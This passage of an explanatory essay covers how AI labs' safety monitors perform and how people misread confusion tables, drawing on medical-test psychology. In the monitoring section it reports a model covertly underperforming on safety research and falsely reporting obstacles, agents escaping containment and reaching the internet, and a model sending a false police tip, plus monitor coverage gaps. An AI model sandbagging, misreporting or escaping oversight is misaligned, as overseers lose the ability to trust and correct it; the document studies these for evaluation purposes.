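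This is a random audit of the probes' silences, and each failure it finds represents 20. One could use the counts to estimate p01 for the probes, though a failure that the reviewer also missed would still be counted as a correct silence. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so the audit doesn't cover them.

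OpenAI gives no detection rates in the post, as Diario TI notes, so outsiders can't complete a table. False alarms are evidently common enough to matter, because OpenAI lets alerts wake staff at night only for frontier training runs. The post does describe individual detections. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its current monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real break-in. In September, the monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model that had reached the internet during training. Both detections belong in p11, but they can't be used to estimate it without the total number of cases.

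In a passage quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI says researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. A later test on matched tasks found that Astra completed about 10 per cent of hidden requirements when the task looked like safety research and about 16 per cent when it looked like capabilities work. This difference in averages shows that something is wrong but not which sessions failed, so it can't supply the label that a joint table needs for each run.

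Anthropic has published more complete counts for one case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that filters for biological weapons content had been off for eleven months on platforms where contractors rate its models. The logging of alerts was off too, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports, so there was no record of what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later ran another model over all of the roughly 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the results:

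| Source of the flagged exchanges | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate tests of the safeguards | 378 |
| Other contractors' exchanges | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

The alarm rate was therefore about 9 in a million. Reviewers read all 62 other exchanges and a sample of 30 from the deliberate tests. They found no clearly malicious use, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. If failure means malicious use by a contractor, p11 was zero or close to it, and nearly all the alarms were false. Many of the deliberate tests would count as correct alarms if failure instead means dangerous content.

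The filters had blocked nothing, so the exchanges show what the models wrote. But the published account reports no random check of the exchanges the second model did not flag. If one in a million of those was a real failure, there would be about 133 misses, far more than the number of contractor exchanges anyone read.

Anthropic reviews only a 0.2 per cent sample of some other traffic, according to Diario TI. A random sample of that size can estimate how often common failures occur, but it will usually miss rare ones. A failure visible in one transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of appearing in the sample, and one visible in 100 transcripts has an 18 per cent chance. The incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests were in this lightly sampled traffic. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for affected tests and identified four, according to *Anthropic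 scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). Each test may contain many runs, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a failure rate.

Google DeepMind has used a prototype monitor to review about a million tasks by programming agents. Diario TI reports that, according to the company, most flagged events came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent. This description doesn't include the number of flags, so readers can't calculate even the alarm rate from it. The reported causes also don't show how many alarms were false, because an agent that deletes the wrong files through a misunderstanding has still failed.

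All of these figures depend on how many sessions are monitored. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes extending monitoring to more of its internal agents. A monitor can't raise an alarm about a session it doesn't cover, so a table for the whole company should count that session as a silence. If a monitor catches 80 per cent of failures where it runs, but a tenth of all failures happen elsewhere, it catches only 72 per cent of failures overall.

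Labels can also arrive late. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during internal use or testing, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September. If a predictor had raised no alarm on that run, a table compiled in August would have counted it as correct.

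## Experiments on how people read the tables

The running example's predictor raises an alarm on 80 per cent of the flights that would crash. An operator who knows that figure may conclude that when the alarm sounds, the drone has an 80 per cent chance of crashing. The real chance is the predictor's precision, 30 per cent. Such an operator confuses the chance of an alarm given a failure with the chance of a failure given an alarm. Psychologists have studied this mistake for decades, mostly with medical tests.

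The best-known example is the mammography problem. One per cent of 40-year-old women who go for routine screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and for 9.6 per cent of those without it. What is the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer? Here is the joint table, with counts for 1,000 women and joint probabilities in brackets:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
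|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 8 (0.008) | 95 (0.095) | 103 (0.103) |
| Negative test | 2 (0.002) | 895 (0.895) | 897 (0.897) |
| Total | 10 (0.010) | 990 (0.990) | 1,000 |

Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, so the chance that a woman with a positive test has cancer is 7.8 per cent. David Eddy reported in 1982 that 95 out of 100 physicians put the chance between 70 and 80 per cent, about ten times too high. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite this result in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995) and argue that the error comes largely from how the numbers are presented.

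### Counts and probabilities

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each problem had four versions. Two used the usual three rates: how common the condition is, how often the test detects it, and how often the test is positive in people who don't have it. The other two used only a pair of joint figures: how many people test positive, and how many both test positive and have the condition.

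Within each pair, one version used probabilities and the other used natural frequencies, counts that all come from one population. As a natural frequency, the detection rate is "8 of every 10 women with breast cancer", where the 10 are all the women with cancer among the original 1,000. Each student saw every problem in two versions, a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the written working were right.

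| Information given | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Three rates | 16% | 46% |
| Two joint figures | 28% | 50% |

Joint probabilities therefore worked better than conditional ones, but counts worked better still.

When students were given the three rates as probabilities, about 15 per cent of their answers were the detection rate, the same mistake the physicians made. The joint versions didn't include the detection rate, so students couldn't make that mistake, but about 22 per cent of the answers to those versions were the joint figure, whether it was given as a probability or a count. In the mammography problem, that means answering 0.8 per cent instead of 7.8. Someone who read the drone table this way would think that only 4 per cent of alarms are right, and might well start ignoring them.

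In a second study, with 15 students, the researchers replaced "the probability is 1 per cent" with "1 per cent of women". Students solved about as many tasks with the new wording (60 of 540) as with the old (66 of 540). Describing p11 as "4 per cent of all runs" is therefore unlikely to help readers as much as "40 of 1,000 runs" would.

### How many readers still fail

Counts, or natural frequencies, have also helped medical students, managers and physicians. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015), medical students gave 7 per cent correct answers with probabilities and 45 per cent with natural frequencies. In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (2015), managers gave 20 per cent correct answers with probabilities and 39 per cent with natural frequencies. Physicians tested by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999)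 gave 46 per cent correct answers with natural frequencies.

The average success rate over many experiments is lower. McDowell and Jacobs combined 35 studies with 9,611 participants in a 2017 meta-analysis and found 4 per cent correct answers with probabilities and 24 per cent with natural frequencies (counts). In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) found that many of the readers who failed with counts had turned them back into probabilities and then got the harder calculation wrong.

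The advantage of counts also depends on what they replace. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an earlier stage of the meta-analysis, found a smaller effect when both versions gave joint figures. That fits the Salzburg results, where the gain from using counts was 30 percentage points with the three rates and 22 with the joint figures.

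### Why counts help

One explanation is that counts make the arithmetic easier. A reader who has only the three rates must calculate:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096)

With counts, the same answer is 8 / (8 + 95). *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014) varied the number of steps needed to solve problems stated in natural frequencies. The share of correct answers fell from 55 per cent with one step to 10 per cent with four.

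Other psychologists think counts help mainly by showing how the groups nest. The reader can see that the 8 women with cancer are among the 103 who test positive, who are among the 1,000 who were screened. On this view, anything that makes the nesting clear should help, including a diagram. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also argue that human minds evolved to learn from cases met one at a time, long before percentages existed. Brase and Hill (2015) write in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* that researchers largely agree on how to write problems that people can solve, and disagree mostly about why the methods work.

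Both explanations suggest that a table of joint probabilities should work well, because the multiplication is already done and the cells add up to visible totals. In *Effects of visualizing statistical information* (2015), Binder, Krauss and Bruckmaier tested this on 259 German pupils aged 16 to 18. Some saw only the text of a problem, and others also saw a two-by-two table or a tree diagram. The tables contained either joint probabilities or counts.

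| Material | Correct with probabilities | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2% | 26% |
| Text with a table or tree | 6% | 51% |

The second row combines the results for tables and trees, which did not differ significantly. The 6 per cent is a poor result for joint probabilities, especially as the pupils had learned to use such tables at school. In either format, pupils can get the answer by dividing the same two entries, so neither the number of steps nor the nesting can explain the whole gap.

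Two features of the experiment may have widened the gap between the two groups. Pupils given counts could answer "80 out of 1,030", while those given probabilities had to do the division. The text beside the probability table also stated the three conditional rates, and some pupils may have tried to work from those instead. Pupils might do better with a joint table printed without the rates, as the 28 per cent in Salzburg suggests.

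### Reading a single cell

The experiments above all asked people how far to trust a positive result. A safety engineer may care more about p01, the share of runs that fail without warning, which a joint table gives directly. In *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss (2024) asked 335 students for joint probabilities of this kind, such as the probability that a woman has breast cancer and gets a negative result. Each student had to give all four joint values for two problems.

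Students did far better with a table of joint probabilities than with a text that gave the three rates. They also did better when the table showed probabilities than when it showed counts, although counts usually have the advantage. They tended to get all four values right or all four wrong, which suggests that few of them only partly understood the question.

Stegmüller and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same pattern. *An Eye-Tracking Study of Statistical Reasoning With Tree Diagrams* (Bruckmaier, Binder and colleagues, 2019) tested only 24 people. When asked for a joint value, 96 per cent were right with a table of probabilities and 79 per cent with a table of counts. In a 2020 study by Binder, Krauss and Wiesner, the figures were 78 and 52 per cent, and only 16 per cent could work out the joint probability from the text. People probably did better with the probability tables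 because a joint probability is one number to copy, whereas "2 out of 1,000" requires the reader to pick two numbers and pair them correctly.

The best format therefore depends on the question. Readers can find how often the drone crashes without warning, 0.01, directly in the joint table. If they want to know how often alarms are right, they would probably do better with counts, and better still if the author writes out "40 of 135 alarms were right".

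### Redesigned confusion matrices

In machine learning, a two-by-two table of predictions and outcomes is usually called a confusion matrix. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) first asked 102 people without technical training what they found hard about one. Of these, 98 per cent had trouble with terms such as "true positive" and "false negative", and more than half were unsure in which direction to read the table. *Visualization of Confusion Matrix for Non-Expert Users* (2014) had already identified a related problem with having to read both down the columns and across the rows.

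The researchers then tested five designs on 483 people recruited online, none of whom had encountered a confusion matrix before. Each person saw one design, which showed how well an algorithm had predicted whether defendants in two groups would re-offend. One design was the standard matrix. The other four used plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended", in a matrix, a tree diagram, a bar chart and a flow chart from prediction to outcome.

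Four of the 11 questions asked for the number in a single cell. Another four asked people to compare the groups or work out a percentage, and the last three were about a new defendant, for example how likely someone who won't re-offend is to be labelled high risk. These are the average numbers of correct answers:

| Design | Single cell (of 4) | Comparison or percentage (of 4) | New defendant (of 3) | Total (of 11) |
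|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 2.75 | 2.63 | 1.27 | 6.65 |
| Plain labels | 3.58 | 2.86 | 1.74 | 8.18 |
| Tree diagram | 3.51 | 2.89 | 1.80 | 8.20 |
| Bar chart | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.02 | 8.57 |
| Flow chart | 3.68 | 3.16 | 2.07 | 8.91 |

Changing the labels helped most, and it takes no extra effort. Only the flow chart had a significantly higher total score than the matrix with plain labels. The bar chart did significantly better than that matrix only on the questions about a new defendant.

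Plain labels helped less with harder questions. They raised the score for comparisons and percentages by only 0.23, which could be chance. These questions included two that people often confuse: what percentage of those who did not re-offend were labelled high risk, and what percentage of those labelled high risk did not re-offend. Shen and colleagues combined the scores for all these questions, so the results don't show how many people gave the same answer to both.

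Readers' opinions are a poor guide to whether they have understood. People answered more questions correctly with the flow chart than with the plainly labelled matrix, but they didn't find the flow chart easier. The mismatch between opinion and understanding was much larger in *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023). Almost nobody given percentages interpreted the results correctly, compared with almost 30 per cent of those given natural frequencies, yet the two groups rated the information about equally useful. If an AI developer asked reviewers whether its safety tables were clear, people who had misread them could therefore still say yes.

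### Reporting advice and safety reviewers

In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on diagnostic tests and STARD, a checklist for studies of test accuracy, both recommend reporting the full table of counts.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage do not count frequencies as natural if the researchers chose how many sick and healthy people to include, because the counts then no longer reflect how common the disease is. Test sets enriched with failures have the same problem. In the earlier example with 500 crashes and 500 safe flights, a reader who divided the 400 caught crashes by the 450 alarms would conclude that 89 per cent of alarms are right, when only 30 per cent are right in actual use. Authors who enrich a test set should print the real counts for checking, alongside a table rescaled to 1,000 ordinary runs.

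None of these experiments tested people who decide whether an AI system is safe to use. Most participants were students, and the rest included physicians, managers and paid online workers. Anthropic's test with 1,053 people measured how often they approved dangerous commands, not how well they understood a classifier's error rates. Safety reviewers may be better with numbers than most of these groups, and training might help them further. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (2015) describes an experiment in which brief instruction with trees of natural frequencies made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more coherent.

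A useful experiment would present the same test results to reviewers as joint probabilities, as counts, or as an FNR and FPR, and ask whether they would approve the system. It would also test for mistakes that the medical problems don't cover, such as reading a p01 of 0.01 to mean that the predictor misses 1 per cent of crashes when it misses 20 per cent, or overlooking that a perfect record came from only two failures. Such mistakes could lead someone to approve an unsafe system even if every number in the table were right.
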